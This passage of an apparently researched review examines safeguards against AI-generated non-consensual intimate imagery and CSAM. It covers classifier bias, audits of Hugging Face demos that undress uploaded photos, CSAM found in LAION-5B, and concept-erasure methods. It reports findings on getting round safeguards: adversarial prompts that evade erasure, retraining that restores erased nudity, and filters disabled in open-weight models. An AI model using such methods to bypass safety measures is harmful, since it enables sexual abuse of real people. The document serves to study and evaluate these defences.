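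The size and direction of the bias vary greatly between classifiers. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) used the same annotated web images to compare older filters with newer models that give written reasons for their decisions. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. Giving reasons did not reliably reduce the bias. A platform would have to test its own filter, since results for another classifier may not apply.

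### When violations are rare

The same error rates can produce different results depending on how common the unwanted images are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 uploaded images break a platform's rules, and the filter catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of permitted images (its specificity).

| | Break the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
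| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 18 of the 20 violations but also flags 49 permitted images, so only 27% of its flags are correct. In general, if $p$ is the share of images that break the rules,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{sensitivity}}{p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

About 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe. At that rate, the same filter would have a precision of 92%. A platform that chose the filter based on such a benchmark could find that nearly three-quarters of its flags were false alarms in practice. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the 49 false alarms to about 10.

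Bias makes this worse. Suppose that on a platform where 2% of pictures broke the rules, the CLIP classifier with the trained network caught 90% of the violating pictures of both women and men and had the same false-alarm rates as on web images. About 9% of its flags on pictures of women would be correct, compared with about 74% for men. If the platform automatically removed flagged pictures, most of the pictures of women it removed would be permitted ones. Human review would prevent some of these removals, but it would take moderators' time and expose them to disturbing images.

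### Civitai's labels and OpenAI's

Two moderation systems can also disagree because they use different rules. Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on the example images in 4,704 paid requests on Civitai and compared the results with Civitai's own ratings. They applied the same R-or-higher rule as before to Civitai's ratings. For OpenAI's results, they counted a request as explicit if the service flagged any of its images for sexual content, violence, graphic violence or self-harm.

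The two systems agreed on 77% of requests. Some agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two systems assigned labels independently at their actual rates. Civitai's ratings classed about 45% of the requests as explicit and OpenAI's service flagged 31%, so $p_e$ is about 0.52. Kappa is also 0.52, so the systems achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

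These totals imply that Civitai alone labeled about 850 requests explicit, and OpenAI alone about 230. When Ghosh and colleagues counted R-rated requests as safe, agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.63, so much of the disagreement concerned R-rated material, which includes partial nudity and adult themes. The researchers conclude that Civitai labels content more conservatively. Neither system is a neutral standard, so the 23% disagreement isn't an error rate for either. But it shows that the share of content counted as explicit may change considerably from one system to another.

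### Why nudity filters can't detect consent

Even a perfectly accurate nudity filter can't separate NCII from lawful adult content, because consent isn't visible in a picture. If 50 of 1,000 explicit pictures were NCII, the filter would flag all 1,000, including 950 that may be lawful.

A nudity filter could also make the opposite mistake and let NCII through. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) point out that an image can be NCII without full nudity, such as a picture altered to remove a woman's hijab.

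Filters are also poor at judging the context of images that show nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers and found that they could not reliably distinguish artistic from pornographic nudity by appearance, even after further training. *What counts as harm?* (2026) ran commercial moderation tools on 100 thumbnails from pornographic sites. The tools flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation. Detecting strangulation would still not establish whether a picture showed a consensual performance or an assault.

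*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) explains that consent is not in question for sexual images of minors (CSAM), so authorities can keep databases of known illegal images and software can look for matches. A similar database for adults is harder to build because an image doesn't record whether the person consented. Matching also misses newly generated images because it only finds ones that someone has already identified.

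Detecting whether an image is AI-generated doesn't solve the problem either. Qiwei and colleagues argue that authenticity and consent are independent, because a nude image can be self-expression or abuse whether it is synthetic or real. An "AI-generated" label can correct a viewer's false belief, but it leaves the degrading picture online. For victims whose real photographs have leaked, a tool that certifies the images as authentic could remove the doubt that protects them. The researchers recommend that platforms use detection privately to prioritise or suppress suspected NCII rather than attach a public label.

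They also argue that platforms should weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, because a temporary restriction on consensual content can often be undone while the harm from abuse can't. This is a good reason to hide a reported image during an investigation, but a weaker one to block all nudity automatically, because even a fairly accurate filter can affect many permitted images, as the earlier example shows.

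### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts free browser demos called Spaces, which let people use a model without installing anything. Its policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) ran three tests of how the policy works in practice.

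They began with the demos' code. On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of checking the output, typically with Stable Diffusion's filter, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The code would not necessarily reveal any safeguards in a model's weights or any checks run by an outside service that a demo calls. The language model may also have misread some files.

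Their next test showed that missing filters mattered. The researchers identified nine models behind the image-editing demos that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person with a plain request to undress her. Seven complied with this single request, without any tricks, so the ability was easy to reach. Nine models are too few, though, to estimate what share of models across the site would comply.

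Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. But running a model on a company's own servers doesn't guarantee refusal, because the operator has to choose to enforce a limit. Qiwei and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 3 million of the 4.4 million images requested from xAI's Grok in one week around the start of 2026 were sexualised.

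For the third test, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for over a week. The Spaces generated nothing and returned an error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4, a vision-language model, classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

| Requests | Share as reported | Share of all requests | Approximate number |
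|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all | 73% | 789 |
| Sexual, aimed at undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 61% | 655 |
| Sexual, involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 4.9% | 53 |

Of the people users tried to undress or sexualise, 95% were women. Only 3.6% of requests included recognisable individuals, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated. Downloadable likeness models mostly depict celebrities, but an image editor needs only one photograph, so users can target anyone whose picture they have.

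Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such demos because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. That reasoning is sound when the comparison is with demos that are advertised as sexual. As an estimate for ordinary image editors, the figure could be too low or too high, since people whom mainstream services have refused may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar demo. The error message may also have led some users to reword and resubmit failed requests, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't correct for that. The team recorded no accounts or device identifiers, so the 789 sexual requests could have come from far fewer people.

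The figure for minors is especially sensitive to classifier errors. If Gemma wrongly assigned that label to 1% of the other sexual requests, about seven of the 53 would be errors. It could also have missed some requests involving minors. Even with such errors, these demos would have received dozens of requests for CSAM in a week of ordinary operation.

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a later technical note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), gives the share involving children as "up to 4.5%". Most of the apparent conflict with the report's 6.7% disappears if the note's figure is a share of all requests. The report's figure is a share of sexual requests, which were 73% of the total, so it equals 4.9% of all requests ($0.067\times0.73$). The remaining gap is about four requests out of 1,081, and the note doesn't explain it.

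The report led to a letter asking Hugging Face how it had reviewed these tools (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

### A test for preserved identity

Bouchaud and Faddoul propose a way for platforms to find demos that can produce NCII. An automatic tester sends a demo a picture of a person and asks for a sexualised version. It then checks the result in two ways. One program compares the face in the output with the face in the original, and another looks for sexual content. With $x$ for the original picture and $y$ for the result, the tester flags the demo if

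$$\text{face similarity}(x,y)>\tau \quad\text{and}\quad y \text{ is sexual}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the tester. If a demo returns a nude of a different, invented person, it fails the first condition, so the tester doesn't flag it. A nudity detector alone would treat the two results alike. The test picture can be AI-generated, which avoids making a sexual image of a real person.

AI Forensics built a program that automatically tests image-editing demos on Hugging Face Spaces, and by August 2026 it had found several that could undress an arbitrary person. According to the note, 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a common framework that usually lets other programs send requests automatically. The note cites this figure in response to critics who had argued that Hugging Face couldn't moderate Spaces because they run arbitrary code. It gives no error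 rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how many demos it would miss or wrongly flag.

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the face threshold is arbitrary. A strict threshold would miss altered but recognisable faces, and a loose one would match different people who look alike. Ordinary nudity detectors would also miss requests that sexualise someone who remains dressed, which occurred in the team's own data. The comparison needs an original photograph, so it can't detect a model that produces a celebrity from a name alone. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition for such cases.

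Preserved identity also doesn't prove abuse, because an adult who edits her own photograph would get the same result as someone who edits it without her permission. The test identifies tools that make NCII possible, and a platform must then decide whether to remove them, block sexual edits of uploaded photographs of people or require some evidence of consent. Preserved identity is still a more precise target than nudity in general, since it leaves out images of invented adults.

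### Legal and ethical limits on testing

Researchers know more about false alarms than about misses, partly because explicit test images are hard to obtain responsibly. Leu and colleagues did not measure how many explicit images their three classifiers missed, citing a lack of reliable datasets and ethical concerns about downloading and possessing such images. Qiwei and colleagues want researchers to stop assembling datasets from sexual images without the subjects' consent, since people in public pictures have not necessarily agreed to such use. Following that advice would protect those people but make miss rates harder to measure.

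*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it discusses gives researchers a widely usable lawful way to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Generating an image to prove that a safeguard has failed could itself be a crime. Researchers can test harmless substitutes, but the paper warns that these may overstate the results. A filter that blocks the substitutes may not block CSAM.

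*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) assesses whether someone has fine-tuned a model on harmful content without producing any output from it. The researchers needed adult images, so they first ran a detection tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn over the collection and removed anything it flagged. Methods like this could help platforms screen uploaded models lawfully. However, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, enforcement may require proof that a developer trained a model on a particular person together with nude or sexualised images, and nobody has a reliable way to show this from the model.

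Testing can also harm the people who do it. Ghosh and colleagues used a single human annotator to limit exposure to disturbing images, so they had no second opinion. Another paper titled *Position* (2026), on AI-generated CSAM, lists testers' exposure as an open problem. Automated testing and blurred images can reduce exposure, but the paper says thorough testing still needs people, because image models are vulnerable to unusual prompts that automated methods may not anticipate.

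The AI Forensics experiment involved similar compromises. The team generated no images from users' requests, stored no identifying data about users, told them not to submit personal information, and informed Hugging Face before publishing. But users thought they were using a working tool, and the people in the uploaded pictures had no say in the experiment. The team recognised that its report could lead more people to the demos, but judged that the public interest outweighed this risk because many people were already using them.

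Qiwei and colleagues argue that such difficulties don't excuse the field for neglecting the subject. They examined 39 widely cited papers on detecting or marking synthetic media, published between 2020 and 2025. Thirty-four didn't mention NCII, five mentioned it in passing, and none presented a defence designed specifically against it. Their search terms favoured work on detection and watermarking, so the result doesn't cover all safety research. Still, it suggests that the best-known defences were built to counter deception rather than sexual abuse.

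They ask researchers to involve specialists in sexual violence from the design stage, to protect staff who review the material, and to judge defences by whether they reduce abuse. They also criticise filters and changes to model weights for relying on the operator's cooperation. A defence that fails against an expert may still stop a teenager or former partner with little technical skill, so they consider imperfect protection worthwhile. Accuracy scores don't measure whether such protection reduces abuse in practice.

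## Evidence on removing explicit content from the model itself

A safety filter is separate from the model, so people who run an open-weight model can switch it off. Developers can also make the model itself worse at producing explicit images, whatever software it runs in, by leaving such images out of its training data or by altering its weights after training. Users can still train the model further, so the value of these safeguards depends largely on how much effort it takes to undo them.

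### What audits found in LAION-5B

The early Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset from the nonprofit LAION. It contains about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each paired with a short text from the image's web page. LAION's team used a classifier to score each image from 0 to 1 for sexual content. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the classifier flagged 3% of the images, or about 175 million. The team removed material it judged illegal but kept the other flagged images, with their scores, so that users could decide what to exclude. It also warned that the classifier made mistakes and that nobody should rely on its scores to create a safe dataset for a finished product.

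*Multimodal datasets* (2021) used LAION's public search page to search an earlier LAION dataset of about 414 million image-text pairs, and reported pornography and misogynistic stereotypes in it. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) notes that nearly 30% of the pairs in the English part of LAION-5B are duplicates. This is a problem because a model that sees the same picture many times in training can memorise it and reproduce it almost exactly.

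In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in the dataset. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known CSAM and used classifiers to find further candidates, which outside organisations then verified. The researchers did not view any abuse content, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group said the images were probably influencing what AI tools could produce and reinforcing the abuse of victims who appeared repeatedly. The audit examined the dataset rather than the models, so it could not measure that influence.

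LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) reports that it then worked with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known material. LAION removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.6 million, including 1,008 that Stanford had reported. The lists produced 2,861 matches in total, so some links must have appeared on more than one.

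LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to suspected CSAM, because many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable for material the organisations already knew about, but the dataset could also have contained unidentified material that the figure doesn't include.

In August 2024 LAION released two cleaned versions of LAION-5B. One omits about 65 million pairs (1.1%), and the other omits about 176 million (3%) to remove most of the lawful explicit content as well. Neither changes models already trained on the original. Stanford had therefore recommended ending distribution of those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway, which had partnered with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

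### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI changed its approach to training data twice, which gives researchers a rough natural experiment. The 1.x models of 2022 were trained on web images with little filtering. For the 2.x models, released from November 2022, the company filtered images with LAION's classifier for explicit content, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. It set the limit at a score of 0.1, much stricter than the 0.45 that LAION later chose for its safer dataset. SDXL came out in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about explicit training data. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on such data.

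They searched Civitai for models that users had built from each generation:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tagged explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of explicit to other models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models, implied by the ratio | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |
| Explicit share of all models, implied by the ratio | 33% | 17% | 41% |

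The researchers describe the ratio as explicit models to non-explicit models. A ratio of 0.49 therefore means 49 explicit models for every 100 non-explicit ones, not that 49% of all models are explicit.

The size of the difference between 1.x and 2.x depends on which row one uses. The 1.x models have 199 times as many explicit derivatives (37,075 ÷ 186), but their ratio is only about 2.5 times as high (0.49 ÷ 0.20). The two results are consistent because 1.x also has about 81 times as many non-explicit derivatives:

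$$\frac{37{,}075}{186}\approx 81\times2.45\approx199$$

Most of the 199-fold gap therefore reflects how few people built anything on 2.x. If 2.x had kept 1.x's ratio of explicit to non-explicit models, it would have had about 456 explicit models rather than 186, alongside its 930 non-explicit ones.

Whether to adjust for popularity in this way depends on why 2.x was unpopular. Some of the reasons were unrelated to nudity. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI had also changed how the model processed prompts, which made it harder to imitate particular artists. If users left for that reason, there would have been fewer explicit models even without the data filter. In that case popularity is a confounder, and the 199-fold figure greatly overstates the filter's effect.

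But the filter may have driven people away. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said the community had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't generate explicit content. If many people left for that reason and took their non-explicit projects with them, the 2.5-fold figure leaves out part of the filter's effect. The records don't include users' reasons, so the filter's effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. Kamachee and colleagues call the association strong but acknowledge that the models' design and the community's preferences may have contributed.

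Their image searches have the same problem, and it is more extreme. Three search terms returned a total of 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. The two larger totals are minimums because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. An image that matches more than one term may also be counted more than once. There is no comparable count of non-explicit images to show how much people used each model generation overall.

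Stable Diffusion 1.x remained available, so anyone who wanted explicit images could keep using it and had little reason to adapt 2.x. The low count for 2.x shows that people preferred other models for this purpose, but not how many would have given up or trained the missing ability into 2.x if they had had no alternative.

### What filtered models can still learn

A cleaner experiment trains models of the same design on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, which removes the effect of popularity. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), by Ana-Maria Cretu and her colleagues, did this with a different filter, which removes pictures of children to guard against CSAM. They measured the filter's effect with a harmless substitute and concluded that such filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight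 ones.

Filtering a training dataset gives only limited protection, for two reasons. First, filters miss some images. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from the research centre CISPA, reports that the detection methods tested found about 94% of the relevant pictures. At that rate, filtering a dataset with 100 million such pictures would leave 6 million behind. Second, further training can put a concept back even if the filter was perfect.

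The filter also changed pictures unrelated to abuse. When the researchers asked for a picture of a mother, the models trained on filtered data left out the baby, as expected, but also drew noticeably older women. The filter had removed many pictures of young mothers with their children. A filter for nudity could have similar side effects, for example on medical illustration or classical art, but this experiment didn't test that.

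In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty: models can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen blue cups and red teapots can usually draw a blue teapot, even if its training data contained none. Removing every example of an unwanted combination may therefore be less effective than it appears. They also note that retraining a model on cleaner data is expensive.

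Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough further training can always add explicit content to a filtered model, but they still recommend filtering because users must then do that training before they can misuse the model. This is compatible with Cretu's conclusion, since her team asked whether a determined person could succeed, while Kamachee and colleagues are concerned with how many people will make the effort. Sharing weakens their argument, because once one person has trained a filtered model to produce explicit images and uploaded it, everyone else only has to download it. The 186 explicit derivatives of 2.x show that some people did this training even though easier models were available.

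Some training-data filters may do little to prevent a model from being used for explicit content. Alibaba reported filtering all of the training data for its video model Wan 2.1 for inappropriate content. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and one other site, the Wan family accounted for 62% of the explicit models in their results, compared with 41% of the others. Alibaba's report doesn't specify how strict the filter was, and the company didn't answer the researchers' questions, so they couldn't tell why it had so little apparent effect.

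### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure starts with a trained model and changes its weights so that it no longer readily produces something. It requires much less computation than training a new model. The methods differ, but one training objective is enough to show the idea. It comes from Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, who designed it to resist later retraining as well. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget teapots. The training program takes pictures of teapots, adds noise as in ordinary training, and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

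$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\Big]+\beta\sum_j\text{MSE}(h_j,n_j)$$

The expression inside the brackets is the squared error, which ordinary training reduces, and $\mathbb{E}$ means its average over many pictures and noise levels. The minus sign reverses the goal, so minimizing the whole expression increases the network's error on teapots. For example, an error of 0.1 contributes −0.01, while an error of 0.5 contributes −0.25, which is lower.

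The second term applies inside the network, which has many layers that each pass their results to the next. Here $h_j$ is the result from layer $j$ when the network processes a teapot, and $n_j$ is random noise with the same average and spread. MSE is the mean squared difference between $h_j$ and $n_j$, and $\beta$ sets how much this term counts. Making the term small scrambles the network's internal representation of teapots.

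Abdalla and colleagues include this term because a network can draw teapots badly and still represent them well internally. The final picture depends on the earlier layers, so it can contain less information about the request than they passed on, but not more. If the earlier layers keep that information, a little retraining may be enough to reconnect it to the output.

On its own, this objective would also damage the model's pictures of many things other than teapots. The program therefore alternates it with ordinary training on harmless pictures. Each erasing step starts from the weights that the last step of ordinary training produced. Using an approximation, the researchers show that this order adds a correction to the update, which helps keep erasing the concept and preserving everything else from working against each other.

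Many other methods leave most of the model's knowledge in place and change how it responds to a caption. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call this avoidance, as opposed to removal. A model that avoids teapots might draw a vase when asked for a teapot, although it still contains what it needs to draw one. It can be hard to tell from ordinary pictures alone whether a method has achieved avoidance or removal.

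### Suppression and damage to ordinary images

Erasure works fairly well against people who simply ask for the erased concept. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), the original Stable Diffusion model reproduced the chosen concepts 96.1% of the time. Three erasure methods reduced this to 26.5%, 18.5% and 15.0%. With prompts designed to get around the erasure, the rates were 66.7%, 36.9% and 14.8%. Only the third method had been trained to withstand such prompts.

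Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. They asked each altered model for the erased concept, then used an automated search to look for knowledge that remained in the model. Finally, they asked for unrelated concepts to measure the damage. The percentages show how often an image classifier recognised the concept in question:

| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
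|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

All seven methods appear successful with ordinary prompts, but the search reveals differences between them. The methods that removed the concept most thoroughly also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Across the seven, the correlation between the last two columns is about 0.92. Gradient ascent, which uses little more than the first term of the objective above, left almost nothing for the search to find but had the lowest score on unrelated concepts. Some methods that withstood this search failed when the researchers looked for remaining knowledge in other ways, which complicates the ranking.

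These percentages come from tests on everyday objects and famous styles, so they may not carry over to nudity. Nudity is a broader concept than a teapot and overlaps more with what a developer wants the model to keep producing, including ordinary pictures of people. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce image quality where safe and unsafe pictures look alike.

Later work has reduced the damage without eliminating it. *AEGIS* (2026) combines training against adversarial prompts with several measures to protect other concepts, but still reports that the altered model is less useful overall than the original. In September 2026, Mansi and colleagues tested twelve published methods in one system because earlier papers had used different data, metrics and settings. They report significant trade-offs between erasing nudity and preserving image quality, which the inconsistent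 earlier tests had hidden.

Five of the twelve methods steer the model while it generates a picture, without changing its weights, so a person running the model at home could leave them out, as with a safety filter. Only the other seven build the protection into the model file that people download.

Nearly all of this research also uses old models. Eleven of the twelve methods in the new testing system run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and the twelfth uses a variant made for safety. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) uses the same model for its main experiments. Newer models such as Flux handle text and images differently, so methods that alter the older design's cross-attention layers may not work as well on them.

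The October paper tests erasing particular people from a model rather than nudity. Its benchmark has 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep. This approach would leave lawful adult content alone and target the likenesses that NCII depends on. But a developer can only erase people on a list, and the list won't include private individuals whom others target with a single photograph.

### Resistance to further training

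People who have a model's weights can often restore an ability that was erased from it. Whether the erasure lasts therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one kept on a company's servers, and researchers have begun to measure this separately.

Abdalla and colleagues compared their method, GIFT, with an older erasure method, ESD, and with IMMA, an earlier attempt to make models resist retraining. In one test, they tried to reteach Van Gogh's style to protected copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ESD model recovered the style within 100 training steps (small adjustments of the weights). The GIFT model showed no sign of it until about step 600, when it began to copy the training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. The IMMA model produced noise throughout, but IMMA also spoiled the model's ability to learn harmless things.

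For explicit content, the researchers displayed results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps. The GIFT model still produced noisy or failed images after 2,500 steps, and it could still learn a harmless subject. Kamachee and colleagues cite this as resistance to up to 2,500 steps, but the displayed test ended there, so protection might last longer or fail soon afterwards. The figure also comes from one model and a small set of pictures, and it can't be used to estimate how much work an attacker would generally need to do.

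GIFT needs a representative collection of the unwanted material, and the researchers have tried it on only one concept at a time. They say future techniques might get around it. They also found that an extra round of training on an ordinary landscape improved the model's safe images and its resistance to being retrained on explicit material, but they leave explaining why to later research.

A model that produces less nudity isn't necessarily harder to retrain. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tested variants of two erasure methods. Adding noise during erasure cut one model's nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224 and improved its unrelated images. But the measure of how long the model took to relearn the harmful content also fell slightly, from 538 to 524. Testing only the images would therefore have favored the variant that was slightly easier to reverse.

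### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these measures a developer has used. Stability AI named the classifier and cut-off for Stable Diffusion 2 but gave no such information for SDXL. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, which makes it hard to tell how much current image models still rely on LAION's datasets. Cretu says that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without explaining which ones they have adopted or how well they work.

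Kamachee and colleagues checked the documentation for ten popular families of open-weight video models. They chose families with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025, and looked for five measures:

| Measure | Families | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering explicit training data | 2 | One sentence in a report, and one email |
| Erasure or resistance to retraining | 0 | Nothing |
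| Testing for explicit output | 2 | A passage in a report, and one email |
| Staged release | 0 | Nothing |
| A licence that prohibits NCII | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and fixes problems before publishing the weights. It is the only one of the five that lets a developer learn from real users while it can still change the model for everyone. None of the ten developers reported doing this, and none reported testing whether further training could add or restore the ability to produce explicit images, although such training is a major way people misuse open-weight models.

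The developer of CogVideoX, the only one of the ten to reply to the researchers' questions, sent both emails in the table but didn't specify its methods. The researchers read only English documentation, and some of the developers are based in countries where other languages are used. The table shows how little the developers had disclosed, but some may have taken precautions they didn't mention.

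Kamachee and colleagues also link missing safeguards to misuse. They describe four of the ten families as disproportionately used for explicit content, but only Wan had a larger share of the explicit results than of the other results in every comparison. The other three had a larger share in one comparison each and a smaller one in the rest. The information about safeguards is too sparse, and the results on use too mixed, to show which precautions work. The findings suggest that licences have limited effect, since two of the four families had a licence that prohibited NCII.

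### Whether safeguards matter after earlier releases

Models that can produce explicit images are already on many people's computers, and no developer can recall them. Some people conclude that safeguards in later models are pointless. They argue that if one company filters its training data, users who want explicit content will choose an older model or a competitor's, so the company will lose users without preventing any abuse. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

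Users protested when Stability AI filtered explicit content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and many stayed with the earlier version. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, replied that people could still add explicit content through further training, according to The Decoder. He also said that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model trained on both explicit content and pictures of children. If Kamachee and colleagues are right about SDXL, the company dropped the filter within a year, which suggests that a developer acting alone may find a safeguard hard to maintain.

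Kamachee and colleagues, however, argue that small obstacles add up. They cite research on online piracy, where removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined people could still find free copies. They expect a similar effect on NCII because many who make it are teenagers with little technical skill, who may not look for another tool if the first one fails.

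The comparison with piracy is helpful but imperfect. People who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful substitute, so someone who wants one might give up or might search harder. A pirate also has to search again for every film, while someone who finds a suitable image model can use it indefinitely. Obstacles should therefore work best on people who don't yet have a tool, which fits the emphasis on teenagers.

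Users' behaviour also suggests that old models will not remain good enough, which weakens the argument that it is too late for safeguards. SDXL attracted a large amount of explicit material even though 1.x was still available, so the newer model evidently offered something that people wanted. The gap is wider for video, because an older image model is a poor substitute for a model that can animate a photograph. Safeguards are therefore likely to matter most in models that can do something existing public models cannot.

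Kamachee and colleagues add that the first widely available tools influence what others build. People used the original LAION-5B for years before it was cleaned, and models trained on it remain in use. Each derivative, guide and add-on for a poorly safeguarded model gives newcomers another reason to choose it. Early decisions are therefore especially important, but a safer model also has to compete with everything people have already built for older ones.

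Removing explicit content from a model can be useful even if determined abusers get around it or switch to another model. A model that has learned less about nudity should produce it less often when nobody asked for it, which would help someone illustrating a children's story, for example.

Which side is right depends on what people do when a model refuses or fails. If most of them switch to another model, safeguards in a single model only move the abuse elsewhere, but if many give up, those safeguards prevent harm even though experts can undo them. Counts of derivatives on a platform can't show which happens, because people who give up and people who switch to a private copy of an older model both disappear from the records.

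These safeguards also affect lawful users. Abdalla and colleagues list censorship of legitimate creative work as a risk of their method. Kamachee and colleagues accept that adult content can have consensual uses, and say supporting these uses would require training data collected with consent and a concerted effort against abuse.

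## What happened when platform rules and laws changed

Developers decide what safeguards go into a model, platforms decide which models to host, payment companies decide which platforms to serve, and governments can penalise people at any stage. Civitai had long prohibited sexual images of real people, but it didn't remove the models that could make them until May 2025, in the same week that it lost its card payments.

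### The gap in the rules before 2025

As part of their count of likeness models, Hawkins and colleagues compared the policies of the two main sharing platforms:

| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Prohibited | Prohibited without explicit consent |
| Other images of real people | Allowed, but the person depicted could ask for removal | Prohibited without explicit consent |
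| Likeness models | Not clearly prohibited | Apparently prohibited without consent |

Civitai's rule applied to what people posted on the site, so the page for an add-on of an actor could comply by showing only non-sexual images, even if the file could produce explicit images of her on someone's own computer. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole. Some creators were open about the intended use, and one wrote that the training pictures were explicit. Maiberg, a journalist who had followed the communities that make NCII, reports in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025) that people routinely downloaded likeness models and sexual add-ons from Civitai, used them together elsewhere and posted the results on other sites.

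Civitai had tighter control over its own online image generator. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the site began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms after the outlet published an investigation. The block did not affect files people had downloaded. In the same article, Civitai's chief executive claims that less than 20% of the site's content was rated PG-13 or above. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share among posted images was more than twice that for most of 2023.

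Hugging Face had a stricter written policy than Civitai and fewer likeness models. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, likeness models made up 197 of 5,158 models on Hugging Face (4%) and 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai (18%). The policy may have had little to do with this difference, because Civitai attracts people who want to make pictures and the researchers used different filters to select models from each site.

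It was also unclear what Hugging Face's rule covered. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media wrote in July 2025 that nothing in the policy explicitly prohibited likeness models. The company may have changed the policy between the two accounts, or the writers may disagree about whether a file that can generate images of someone "represents" that person. Hugging Face also enforced its rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a co-founder cited a rule against impersonation without consent to remove a model of Xi, while similar models of Biden stayed up.

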